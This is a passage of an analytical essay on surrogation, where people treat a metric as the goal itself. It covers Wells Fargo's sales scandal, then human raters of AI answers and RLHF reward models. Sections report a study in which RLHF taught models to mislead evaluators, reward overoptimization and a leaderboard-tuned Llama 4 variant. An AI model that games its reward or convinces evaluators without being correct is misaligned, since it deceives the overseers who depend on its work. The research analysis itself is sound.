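The scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo is the usual example of how surrogation can harm a company. Harris and Tayler used it in a 2019 cover story for the *Harvard Business Review*. Tayler also worked on the main surrogation experiments. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's summary, *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, the article says three conditions together produce surrogation: the strategy is abstract, the metric is concrete, and employees accept the metric as a substitute for the strategy, at least subconsciously.

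The official findings leave little doubt about the first two conditions. Wells Fargo relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It said publicly that it started "with what the customer needs", while its branches had targets for the number of products sold. From 2002 to 2016, thousands of employees gave customers millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without their consent, according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. Wells Fargo accepted the government's statement of facts as true in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the department.

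The example does not meet the third condition. Under heavy pressure from management to meet sales goals, employees forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards that nobody had asked for and moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts. People inside the bank called such practices "gaming". Some employees also changed customers' contact details, partly so that colleagues could not reach those customers for a satisfaction survey. Someone who honestly believed that another account meant a better-served customer would have had no reason to block the survey.

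Surrogation may have played a part in the milder practices, such as talking customers into accounts they neither wanted nor needed. Some of the employees who did this may have thought they were helping. Prosecutors had little reason to look for such employees, because sincerely overrating a product, unlike falsifying bank records, is not a crime. The leaders of the branch network knew about the illegal practices as early as 2002 and regarded low-quality sales as a normal part of doing business, so they could evidently tell a good sale from a bad one, whatever they thought of the sales strategy.

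In *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler in MIT Sloan Management Review, the management writer Michael Schrage argues that companies get into trouble because they take measurement too lightly. He says managers settle for indicators they learn nothing from, and that "Leadership, not measurement, is the problem." Wells Fargo fits this argument rather well. Its leaders kept the sales goals despite warnings from their own investigators, one of whom described the problem in 2005 as "spiraling out of control". A better measure might have reduced the damage, but the bank already ran satisfaction surveys and employees found a way around them.

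The reply is less convincing as a general answer to the worry about surrogation. People in the experiments by Choi and colleagues favoured the measure even when it cost them money, and bad leadership can't explain that. A better measure would reduce the harm because it would diverge from the goal less often, but people would still need to notice when it did. Schrage also praises companies such as Google, Amazon and Netflix, for which "their KPIs are their strategy" (KPIs are key performance indicators). Taken literally, that is close to a definition of surrogation. The companies' success doesn't show that this attitude is safe, because he doesn't compare them with companies that thought the same way and failed.

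### Executives who want staff to surrogate

Some executives apparently agree with that advice, at least for the managers below them. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020), in *Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance*, interviewed 27 managers about dashboards, screens that display a few performance measures. The researchers concluded that executives deliberately design dashboards so that operational managers will surrogate.

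*The Diffusion Of Digital Dashboards* (Reinking, 2013), an earlier version of the work, explains the reasoning with an example from banking. A bank wants loans of good credit quality, but credit quality is too complicated to assess from scratch for every borrower. Executives therefore give lending officers simpler tests, such as a company's cash flow or its owner's credit score. Reinking argues that the officers need only apply the tests and don't need to know the underlying goal. A manager at a multinational financial institution similarly said that a clerk in Japan had no reason to care about a strategy from New York. The clerk only had to get each trade ticket right to avoid a worse score, and fewer errors lowered the bank's costs.

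The clerk may not be surrogating. Someone who never had the goal in mind can't lose sight of it, and someone who is careful to protect a score is responding to an incentive. The lending officer is a better and more worrying example. Cash flow will be misleading for some borrowers, and an officer who knows nothing about credit quality can't recognise them. The evidence for deliberate design is also fairly thin. In the 2013 version, strategy emerged as a main theme only after seventeen interviews, and just three more used questions written to explore it. Executives' accounts of what they intended also don't show what their staff came to believe.

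*Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance* (Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, 2020), a follow-up survey of 323 managers, supported the same model. Managers who saw their dashboard as in line with strategy tended to report better personal and organisational performance. The researchers suggest that deliberate surrogation may be beneficial at lower levels. But the survey measured performance as the managers perceived it, and a manager who has surrogated will naturally think that performance is improving when the score goes up, so this method would tend to miss any harm that surrogation does.

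Whether a developer should want surrogation depends on the task. A rater who checks whether an answer stays under 100 words can work like the clerk, since the developer only wants the rule followed. But developers need raters to decide which of two answers is more helpful because nobody could write that goal down as a rule. If those raters apply the guidelines mechanically, the developer loses the judgement it was paying for, especially in cases the guidelines weren't written for.

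### What field data cannot identify

Field data can't show whether someone who chased a measure had confused it with the goal. Suppose two bank employees each sell ten accounts in a week to customers who needed six. One believes that more accounts serve customers better, while the other doesn't believe this but wants the bonus. Their sales records are identical. Interviews help a little, but an employee in trouble has good reason to claim an honest mistake, and one who did confuse the measure with the goal may not know it.

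If nothing else changed, removing the bonus would distinguish the two, since only the second employee should drop to six accounts. But companies rarely change one thing at a time. By the time of its settlement, Wells Fargo had a new chief executive, a new head of the branch network, a stronger compliance program and eight new independent directors out of thirteen. Any of these could have caused a fall in unneeded sales. A company could isolate the effect of pay by dropping the bonus in randomly chosen branches, but it would still need to know how many accounts the customers needed.

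A labeling vendor's logs have the same weakness. They record which answer a rater chose and how long it took, but not why, and for most pairs nobody has established which answer was better. A developer can check raters more easily than a bank can check its staff, because it can add a few conflict pairs with known right answers to raters' ordinary work, while a bank would have to send in actors posing as customers.

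## Why does a measure replace a goal, and when should raters be expected to do it?

A conflict pair with a known right answer can show that a rater prefers the longer text to the correct one, but not why. The reason affects which remedy is likely to work. If raters fall back on length because they are rushed, more time per comparison should help. But if they have chosen long answers for months and come to believe that longer answers are better, extra time may only help them defend the choice. Psychologists and accounting researchers have offered four overlapping explanations, which lead to different predictions about annotators and about the people who write rubrics and reward functions.

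### Answering an easier question

Choi and colleagues took their explanation, attribute substitution, from the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2012), whose chapter *Representativeness Revisited* was first printed in 2002. Substitution happens only when the quality someone is supposed to judge is hard to assess, a related quality comes to mind easily, and the person fails to notice and reject the switch.

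A 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues shows how little it takes to bring a quality to mind. They asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. The dating question had made students think about their love lives, and they used that to answer the happiness question, though presumably none of them believed that happiness consists of dates.

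The same thing could happen on a labeling form. If raters choose the answer with better formatting before they choose the better answer overall, their overall preference should follow formatting more closely than if the questions were reversed. A developer could test this by shuffling the order of the questions, without knowing which answers are correct.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Kahneman and Frederick describe a 1969 survey of 84 people at meetings of mathematical psychologists, some of whom had written statistics textbooks. Their intuitive guesses about statistical questions were substantially wrong, although Kahneman and Frederick note that most of them could have found the right answers with a quick calculation. A reward designer may likewise know that a rubric is only a proxy. But when asked whether it captures what makes a good medical answer, the designer may still answer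 an easier question, such as whether the items are clear and simple to score. If so, designers would probably rate a rubric as more complete when its items are easier to check, even if it covers no more of the goal.

People under time pressure are less likely to notice that they have replaced a goal with a measure. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found in 2000 that people who liked a technology tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, especially when they had to answer quickly. They seem to have used their general liking in place of two separate judgements. A rater who scores an answer on both accuracy and tone should therefore give more similar scores on the two when hurried.

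Attribute substitution alone can't predict which quality will come to mind. In 2003 Jonathan Alevy and colleagues asked sports-card traders to bid on sets of cards. Less experienced traders bid an average of $4.05 for ten cards in good condition, while others like them bid only $1.82 for the same ten plus three in poor condition. They seem to have judged the typical card and ignored the number of cards. A rater who favours long answers makes the opposite mistake, valuing an answer more when it contains extra mediocre material. Substitution can explain both results afterwards, but predicting the second requires an independent reason to expect raters to think of length.

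Traders who saw both sets together bid more for the larger one ($3.32) than for the smaller one ($2.89), presumably because they could see that the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. Preference labeling also shows two answers side by side, but this may not prevent substitution, because neither answer in a conflict pair contains the other and the rater has no such obvious rule to apply.

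### Concrete measures and abstract goals

A measure may come to mind before the goal partly because it is more concrete. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, published in *Management Science* in 2024, compared participants' brain activity as they processed phrases naming measures and phrases naming strategic objectives. Regions that were more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for measures than for objectives, and regions that were less active for concrete words were less active for measures.

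This fits the idea that people find measures easier to grasp, but it doesn't show that concreteness causes surrogation. A phrase such as "survey score" is already more concrete than "customer satisfaction", so it would have been surprising if the brain had treated them the other way round. A direct test would be to make the goal more concrete, leave the measure unchanged, and check whether people surrogate less.

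The study also found that people surrogated less when their brains were more active and when they took longer to respond. The researchers take this as evidence that more thought can reduce surrogation, which is plausible given how time pressure affects other judgements. But the link is a correlation, and people who care about a task may both work more slowly and keep the goal in mind. Causation could also run the other way, with people slowing down because they notice that the measure and the goal conflict.

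Suppose half of a vendor's raters are careful, take 90 seconds over a conflict pair and choose the long wrong answer 20% of the time. The other half are careless, take 30 seconds and choose it 50% of the time. Slower responses would then be correlated with better labels, but making the careless raters wait 90 seconds would not improve their labels if they are careless because they lack interest. A developer would have to assign time limits at random to find out whether time itself helps.

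The concreteness account predicts that raters will rely more on length when the guidelines ask which answer is "more helpful" than when they ask whether the user's program would run if the user followed the advice. It also predicts that reward designers will give too many points to concrete items. For example, a designer might say beforehand that suitable caution matters most in a medical answer, but then give three points for naming the maximum daily dose and one for caution.

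### Coming to believe in the measure

Robert Bloomfield, an accounting researcher at Cornell, suggested in a 2015 paper that surrogation may come from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A manager who raises the survey score for a bonus, knowing that customers gain little, can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the score is a fairly good measure after all, which turns gaming into surrogation. Bentley's 2019 experiment on narrative reporting somewhat supports this explanation, because distorted decisions partly accounted for the effect of pay on beliefs.

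The earlier example with options A and B shows how much difference this could make. There, *s* was the share of a manager's concern that had slipped over to the score, and a $1 bonus lowered the cut-off for picking the high-scoring option A from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose that a manager starts at 0.3 and that each choice of A closes 5% of the remaining distance to 1. After *n* choices,

$$s_n = 1 - 0.7 \times 0.95^{\,n}$$

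After seven choices *s* has reached 0.51, so the manager keeps picking A even if the firm then drops the bonus. Without any change of belief, *s* would have stayed at 0.3 and the manager would have gone back to B. The 5% is invented, but any steady drift in belief would eventually produce the same pattern.

If gaming comes first, whatever encourages gaming should also encourage surrogation. Bloomfield (2017), in *Using the Science of Reporting to Improve the Reporting of Science*, a talk for doctoral students, lists what an organisation can limit to stop people from manipulating a measure: error in the measure, the strength of the incentive, transparency, and people's discretion over what they do and report. A vendor that pays raters for agreement with reference labels may limit none of these. The labels contain mistakes, pay depends on matching them, raters can work out what they tend to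 favour, and each rater is free to choose either answer. Keeping the scoring rule secret would make gaming harder, but it would not stop a rater from substituting length for quality, because the length of an answer is always visible.

However, paying raters more does not necessarily make them believe in the measure more. According to dissonance theory, a large reward can weaken the effect, because people can attribute their behaviour to the money and have less need to justify it. A rater who earns a big bonus for choosing long answers can think "I do it for the money" and still recognise which answer is better. A small bonus that is just enough to change the rater's choice might do more lasting damage to their judgment.

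A reward designer has a reputation and past decisions to defend, even without a bonus per label. We would expect a designer who has trained several models on a reward function and argued for it in meetings to rate it as more valid than an equally well-informed colleague would. The designer's confidence in the function should also rise after defending it in public, even if there is no new evidence.

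### Failing to notice everything else

Akinyele's explanation is inattentional blindness, which does not require confusion. For example, a driver watching a red light while turning may fail to see a pedestrian.

Another problem is that the water-treatment experiment doesn't fit this theory very well. Akinyele explains that inattentional blindness concerns relevant things people don't expect, and the loss of water quality can hardly have surprised participants who had it listed in front of them.

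Annotation may be a better fit. A rater who is checking an answer for tone, length and layout may not notice an invented court case in the sixth paragraph. If so, raters with a checklist would miss faults that aren't on it and be unable to recall them afterwards. A designer who reads sample answers to see whether a new penalty for rudeness has worked may also not notice that the model now agrees with everything the user writes.

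Strictly speaking, a rater who never noticed the invented case has not surrogated, because the rater did not substitute length for truth. The label is just as bad for training, but the remedy would be different, since someone who missed a fault only needs to have it pointed out.

### Quality that shows only later

Even careful raters sometimes can't tell whether the goal was met, because the evidence appears only after they have given their rating. In *Learning from Service Experience Ratings*, Fay and Kozehgaran (2025) study the surveys that businesses send out right after a service. Customers can rate whether the mechanic was friendly, but they find out whether the brakes were repaired properly only weeks or months later. Raters of AI answers are in much the same position when they judge a debt plan, or code that runs today but will be hard to maintain.

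Fay and Kozehgaran use a mathematical model of a business, its employee and its customers, and present no data on real customers. The employee divides effort between being pleasant and doing thorough work that the customer can't see at the time. Rewarding high ratings can draw effort away from the thorough work. Yet customer surveys can also become more valuable when customers care a lot about hidden quality, because an employee who already does thorough work may need only a small incentive to be friendlier in order to satisfy them.

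That reassuring result may not carry over to AI training, because it assumes that the employee does the hidden work out of concern for the customer. When a language model is trained on ratings, nothing rewards hidden quality unless another part of the training does, such as a program that tests the code. Without that, training would favor pleasant answers simply because raters can see that they are pleasant.

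A rater who prefers the pleasant answer for this reason is making a sensible guess, as in the earlier case of the tax question. The preference becomes surrogation if the rater learns how the advice turned out and still favours the pleasant answer. Designers have less excuse, since they can often wait for later results. Designers who surrogate will keep a reward term that raises immediate ratings, even after later results have shown that it does harm.

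The prediction that raters will underweight delayed quality is safer if it rests on the fact that they can't see that quality yet. Construal-level theory offers another explanation, that people think about distant things more abstractly, but the evidence for this has weakened badly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a report of four replication studies, found that distance in time changed how abstractly people thought by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

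### What each condition should do to raters and designers

Raters may also be more likely to replace the goal with the measure when they had no part in setting the goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers who had selected the strategy surrogated less. Substitution could explain this if people more easily bring to mind a goal they chose themselves. Dissonance is harder to apply because people have a reason to stand by whichever they chose, the goal or the measure. Annotators usually choose neither, while reward designers often choose both, so their commitments to the two may conflict.

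The predictions in the table extend findings about managers, or about judgement in general, to people who rate AI answers or design rewards. The strength column describes only the original finding, and applying that finding to AI work adds uncertainty in every row.

| Condition | Prediction for annotators | Prediction for reward designers | Source and strength | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
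| Abstract goal | Rely on length more when told to pick the "helpful" answer than when given a concrete test | Give concrete items more points than their own ranking of goals justifies | Brain-imaging study; weak on what causes surrogation | The wording makes no difference; points match the ranking |
| Single salient measure | Let the feature they rated first decide the overall preference | Think a rubric more complete when its items are easy to check | Kahneman and Frederick, Choi and colleagues; fairly strong | Question order and ease of checking have no effect |
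| Pay tied to the measure | Follow the measure more, and continue after the pay stops | Rate a metric as more valid once their own bonus depends on it | Choi and colleagues, Akinyele; strong on choices, weaker on beliefs | Choices and beliefs return to their old level when the pay stops |
| Little time per item | Give accuracy and tone more similar scores, and pick more long wrong answers | Overlook more gaps in a rubric written in a hurry | Finucane and colleagues, brain-imaging study; moderate | Randomly assigned time limits change nothing |
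| No part in setting the goal | Surrogate more than raters who helped choose it | Surrogate more on a goal they were handed than on one they chose | *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*; moderate | A random half who choose the goal do no better |
| Quality that shows only later | Prefer pleasant answers to sound ones | Keep reward terms that raise immediate ratings despite bad later results | Fay and Kozehgaran; weak, a model without data | Immediate ratings predict later results well; designers drop the harmful terms |
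| Attention fixed on a checklist | Miss unlisted faults and fail to recall them | Miss unexpected behaviour while checking for an intended change | Akinyele; weak, attention not measured | People recall the fault and chose the answer anyway |
| Long practice under pay on the measure | Believe in the measure more from month to month | Trust their own reward function more after defending it | Bloomfield's 2015 proposal, Bentley; weak to moderate | Belief stays flat or falls |

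The results predicted in several rows could have other causes. For instance, raters under time pressure might prefer more long wrong answers because they didn't finish reading them. The developer can control for this by pointing out the false claim to every rater before the clock starts.

### Does practice make it worse?

The two explanations differ most clearly on the effect of experience. If dissonance causes surrogation, raters who are paid on a measure should become more attached to it the longer they work. Substitution alone gives no reason to expect this, because the easier question is as available to new raters as to experienced ones.

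The limited evidence from other fields suggests that experience helps. Highly experienced card traders made the same mistake as novices, but to a much smaller degree, and supervisors who had often evaluated staff were less prone to favour common measures. But traders who overpay lose money and find out. An annotator may label thousands of pairs without ever learning which choices were wrong, so practice could easily make annotators more confident without making them more skilled.

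Dissonance also shouldn't affect every rater equally, because it requires people to sense that they are acting against their own judgement. A rater on flat pay who sincerely takes length for quality feels no such conflict. The tendency to replace the goal with the measure should therefore grow over time mainly among raters who began by gaming an agreement score.

A vendor could check this by randomly assigning new raters to flat pay or to a bonus for agreeing with reference labels biased towards long answers. After two months, it would put everyone on flat pay and give them conflict pairs with the false claim marked. If dissonance affects their choices, the raters who had the bonus should choose more of the long wrong answers than those always on flat pay, and more than a similar group whose bonus ended after a week. They should also give a higher estimate of how often the longer of two answers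 is better. The test would need to run at the start of a shift, because tired raters may also rely on length, and tiredness wears off overnight.

Marking the false claim also helps separate the other explanations. Raters who had failed to notice it should switch to the correct answer almost every time. Those who had substituted length for quality should switch less reliably, because people who correct an intuitive judgement usually don't correct it enough. Raters who have come to believe that longer answers are better may argue that the error is minor and the long answer is still better.

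## Do annotators reward the measure when they compare AI answers?

People who compare AI answers tend to pick longer, better formatted and more confident ones, but it is much less clear that they mistake these features for quality. In most studies nobody tells the raters which answer is better, so choosing the longer one may be a reasonable guess, and sometimes it is the better answer. Studies that get around this problem make human raters look better than the raw votes do, but they also suggest that raters are easily influenced.

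### Bold text and length in a French arena

Compar:IA is a French government website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of these votes. They tested whether answers with more bold text, more words or a more varied vocabulary won more often than expected, given which model wrote each answer.

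When the researchers looked at bold text alone, answers with one standard deviation more of it had 27% better odds of winning. The figure fell to 11% once they accounted for length, other formatting and wording. The corresponding figure for length was 8%. If two answers would otherwise each win half the time, 11% better odds raise one answer's chance of winning to about 53%. Long answers also tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so the researchers can't cleanly separate each feature's contribution.

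The voters are volunteers and nobody scores them against reference labels, so neither pay nor quality checks can explain their choices. They could be inferring quality from formatting, because stronger models may organise their answers better. If formatting were only a distraction, a ranking that corrects for it should agree better with independent tests of what the models can do than the uncorrected ranking does. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less well on all seven such tests, though none of the differences was statistically reliable.

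The results for length also look fairly sensible. Extra length went with 45% better odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% better odds among longer ones. Voters who want a complete answer, and stop caring about length once they have one, would produce this pattern. Voters who mistook length for quality should have kept rewarding it among the longer answers.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% better odds of winning when the voter had sent only one message, and 3% better odds when the voter had sent several. Perhaps voters rely on layout when they have little else to go on. Attribute substitution would predict this, but a sensible voter might also use a weak clue in that situation. People also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. As Zilinskas and colleagues say, settling the matter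 would take an experiment that randomly varies the formatting while keeping the content the same.

### Clinicians who also scored accuracy

On a platform called MOOVE, clinicians compare two medical answers without knowing which model wrote them. They also score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, so researchers can compare each clinician's preference with that clinician's scores. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) did this for about 5,200 comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer*.

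| Score of the preferred answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' data, when the accuracy scores differed, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored higher about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was 93%. There is therefore little sign that clinicians knowingly passed over the more accurate answer. Elhassan and colleagues stress that the preferred answer often scored no higher than the other, and they conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Most of those cases are ties, though, and a clinician who thinks two answers are equally accurate has to choose on some other ground.

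These scores can't rule out that clinicians honestly mistake length for accuracy. A clinician who believes a long answer is accurate because it is long will also give it a high accuracy score, so the score won't contradict the preference. The preferred answers were longer on average. But clinicians gave a failing accuracy score to about half of the longer answers and only a quarter of the shorter ones, so they evidently still notice errors in long answers. The data lack an accuracy score from a second clinician who hasn't stated a preference.

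The study also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But clarity and completeness make an answer better, so we can infer little about surrogation from this.

### Padding, jargon and flattery

Researchers can better test whether a feature causes raters to prefer an answer by rewriting the answer so that, ideally, only that feature changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness to existing answers. For each feature, they paired 100 plain answers with altered versions, and three people judged each pair.

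On the whole, human raters did not favor answers that had been padded or changed in similar ways. If they had confused length with quality, they should have preferred the padded versions. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning the human vote averaged −0.12. People chose the flattering version about half the time, whereas AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

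The study's conditions probably made participants harder to fool. For four of the five features, they earned $1 per submission whichever answer they chose, so they had no financial reason to prefer either. But they had to explain each choice in writing, the researchers warned that they would not accept careless explanations, and nobody could judge more than three pairs per feature. An annotator who is on the two-hundredth comparison of the day and doesn't have to explain it might be easier to fool.

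Ordinary preference data look somewhat different. In a sample of the data behind several popular reward models, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon weakened in the rewritten pairs, which suggests that raters had mostly liked something else that came with it, while the preference for lists grew stronger. Raters may find lists easier to read, in which case this is a real preference rather than a mistake.

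### Confident answers

The best evidence that a surface feature misleads raters about the facts comes from an older paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or hesitantly. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

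People who know a subject usually sound surer of it, so confidence is a fair clue to what a person knows. It is a much weaker clue with language models, because a one-sentence instruction changes how confident their answers sound. The crowdworkers may therefore have made an inference that works in daily life but fails here. Their preference would be surrogation if they still favored the confident answer after someone showed them the error.

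One result does look more like attribute substitution. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. The raters rightly marked it down for relevance, but also for factual accuracy, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. They seem to have formed a general impression and used it to answer the harder question about facts.

A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined what happens when training exploits such mistakes. Skilled people evaluated a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems before and after RLHF. A computer could check these answers. The study reports that the training made answers more convincing without a matching gain in correctness. The evaluators had to judge correctness themselves, so approving a wrong answer shows that they were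 deceived, not that they had stopped caring about the truth.

More recent evidence suggests that a pleasant manner doesn't fool voters in general. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models on requests for advice and counted how often each offered reassurance where the user needed practical help. Models that did this more often had lower ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site similar to Compar:IA (rank correlation −0.71 across 15 models). Voters there may have noticed the missing help, although weaker models also have many other faults that could lower their ratings.

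### Steering raters with a number, a lesson or a question

In all these studies the measure was part of the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead showed a number beside each option to participants who knew the goal. Every RLHF method assumes a rule for how people turn what they value into preferences. Unlike the surrogation researchers, this team wanted to know whether people would follow the assumed rule more closely if nudged.

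Participants learned a simple driving game. Each move usually loses a point, collecting a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. The participants then compared pairs of short driving paths. Under one rule, called partial return, the better path is the one on which the car collects more points. Under another, called regret, it is the one that comes closer to the best possible play.

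The two rules can rank the same two paths differently. For example, one path might pick up a coin on each of three moves, for a total of 0 points, but lead away from the destination. Another might head straight there without coins, for a total of −3. The coin path is better by points but worse by regret. Since the player's goal is the highest score for the whole game, the points in the clip are an imperfect measure of the goal, and regret is close to the goal itself.

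In the main experiment, 39 people saw the points for each path, 43 saw the regret and 42 saw neither. The question was "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. People shifted their labels towards whichever measure they saw. A second experiment trained people to apply one of the rules, and a third changed only the question, asking one group which path had "better immediate outcomes" and another which "reflects better decision-making".

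| Change | People per group | Labels moved towards points in the clip | Labels moved towards best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | No |
| New question | 9 | Slightly (*p* < 0.05) | Not reliably |

The experiment with numbers on screen comes closest to a test of surrogation. Participants earned a flat $5, so they had no bonus to chase. They also knew the scoring rules, so they could have worked out anything the points showed about the goal. Regret, by contrast, is hard to calculate, so people who saw the regret figures may have learned from them which path was better. The main alternative explanation for the points result is that participants took the number as a hint about what the researchers meant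 by "better". They had some reason to please the researchers, since only workers with an approval rating of at least 99% could take part.

The results from training participants and asking new questions are weaker evidence of surrogation, because people who apply a rule they have just learned are following instructions. These experiments are more useful as a warning about guidelines. Labels moved towards the short-sighted measure whenever the researchers tried to move them there, but towards best play only about half the time. One reason is that untrained participants were already fairly close to best play. Fatigue may be another, since participants who had to calculate regret in a new game reported more trouble focusing.

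Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle would end up. The labels shifted towards regret, but not reliably towards the rule the researchers had in mind.

The training and question experiments are small, and their *p*-values probably overstate the certainty because the tests compare labels, and 500 labels from ten people are not 500 independent observations. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people from the question experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment for poor understanding or inattention. The training exclusions were uneven, with 9 of 19 people removed from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group taught about regret, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

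This study gives developers a reason to be careful about what they put on a labeling screen, although nobody in it judged AI answers. If a form shows an automatic "completeness score" beside each answer, raters may well follow it even when the guidelines never mention it.

### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Developers rarely know which answer is right, so they often check whether raters agree. Agreement is itself a measure, and everyone on a labeling project can come to treat it as the goal. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

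Suppose two careful raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 62.5% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.25 if the better answer appears equally often on each side of the screen. Two other raters who always pick the longer answer agree every time, for a kappa of 1, but they are wrong on every pair where the longer answer is worse. A vendor that kept only the raters with the highest agreement would dismiss the careful ones.

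Raters in Ariel and Laban had to imagine an answer without its purely supportive sentences and decide how much useful advice remained. How much they agreed depended heavily on who the raters were.

| Who is compared | Answers | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 4,134 | 0.76 |
| Two outside raters | 191 | 0.79 |
| Outside raters and authors | 191 | 0.82 |
| Two AI judges (GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2) | 4,134 | 0.61 |
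| Outside raters and AI judges | 191 | 0.49 |

The authors developed the scoring rules together, and they acknowledge that their own agreement is high "almost by construction". They rely more on the outside raters, who had no part in writing the rules. That is the right choice, but agreement among outside raters shows only that strangers can apply the rules in the same way. If the rules missed something that matters to people in trouble, everyone who followed them carefully would miss it too. Testing the rules would require finding out whether the advice helped.

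Annotators also agree more on criteria that are easy to judge. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues agreed most on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a similar scale) and least on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). A developer who dropped the criteria with low agreement would drop factual accuracy first.

### From a biased label to a biased model

A moderate bias in the rater is enough to reverse a label. Suppose a rater gives weight 1 to quality and weight 0.8 to length, and the longer of two answers is 0.5 worse and 1 unit longer. The longer answer then has a net advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives its chance of winning:

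$$P(\text{longer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3}} \approx 0.57$$

Without the length term, its chance would be 0.38, so the bias changes the label in about one in five comparisons. A reward model trained on many such labels, from pairs where length and quality vary separately, will learn the weight of 0.8 on length along with the weight of 1 on quality.

A reward model can also learn to score longer answers higher even if its raters never preferred length. Length is much easier to detect than a false claim, so if longer answers in the data are usually better, the model may use length as a substitute for qualities it can't detect. This may explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, on the same rewritten pairs, the correlation between the added features and the reward model's choices averaged +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices.

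What happens next depends on how a change in length affects quality. Suppose that adding *x* units of length to a very short answer changes its quality by

$$Q = 2x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

Useful detail raises quality *Q* up to *x* = 2, and anything after that is padding. Going from 2 to 3 lowers quality by 0.5, as in the pair above. The reward model's score is *Q* + 0.8*x*, which peaks at *x* = 2.8. Early in training, answers get longer and better. As *x* then goes from 2 to 2.8, the reward rises from 3.6 to 3.92 while quality falls from 2 to 1.68.

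Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw the same rise and fall when they used a large reward model in place of the true goal. It occurred both when they trained a model against a smaller reward model and when they picked the highest-scoring of many answers. According to Lambert, the decline came later and was gentler with larger reward models. A larger reward model wouldn't help in the example with the biased rater, though, because it would learn the 0.8 more accurately.

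Some newer reward models favour short answers over long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models preferred a correct answer to a maths problem over an incorrect one. An older model was right 84% of the time when the correct answer was long but only 50% when it was short. The four newer models did better when the correct answer was short. One of them was right 81% of the time in that case and 56% when the correct answer was long. Developers who subtract points for length by default could therefore make some reward models worse.

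Human labels can also reduce the influence of a surface feature. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on about 160,000 human preferences. The extra reward for an eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while the reward for a harmless one rose from −0.85 to 2.09. After this training, the reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. A separate language model often disagreed with those labels too, so some of the labels may have been mistakes.

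Training on preferences doesn't always push a model away from the goal. Ariel and Laban followed one family of models through its stages of training. On requests that needed both sympathy and practical help, the share of answers that offered sympathy instead of help fell from 52% to 14% after the model trained directly on preference pairs.

The danger is greater when a developer tunes a model to please the voters. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. It reached second place, but the public version later landed far down the same leaderboard. Voters may well have enjoyed the enthusiasm, so this doesn't prove surrogation, but the special version's high rank was a poor guide to the model people could use.

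### A test with conflict pairs

A labeling team could test whether its own raters reward the measure instead of the goal. It would need pairs in which the measure favors one answer but raters know the other is better, and it would vary whether raters see the measure and whether their pay depends on it.

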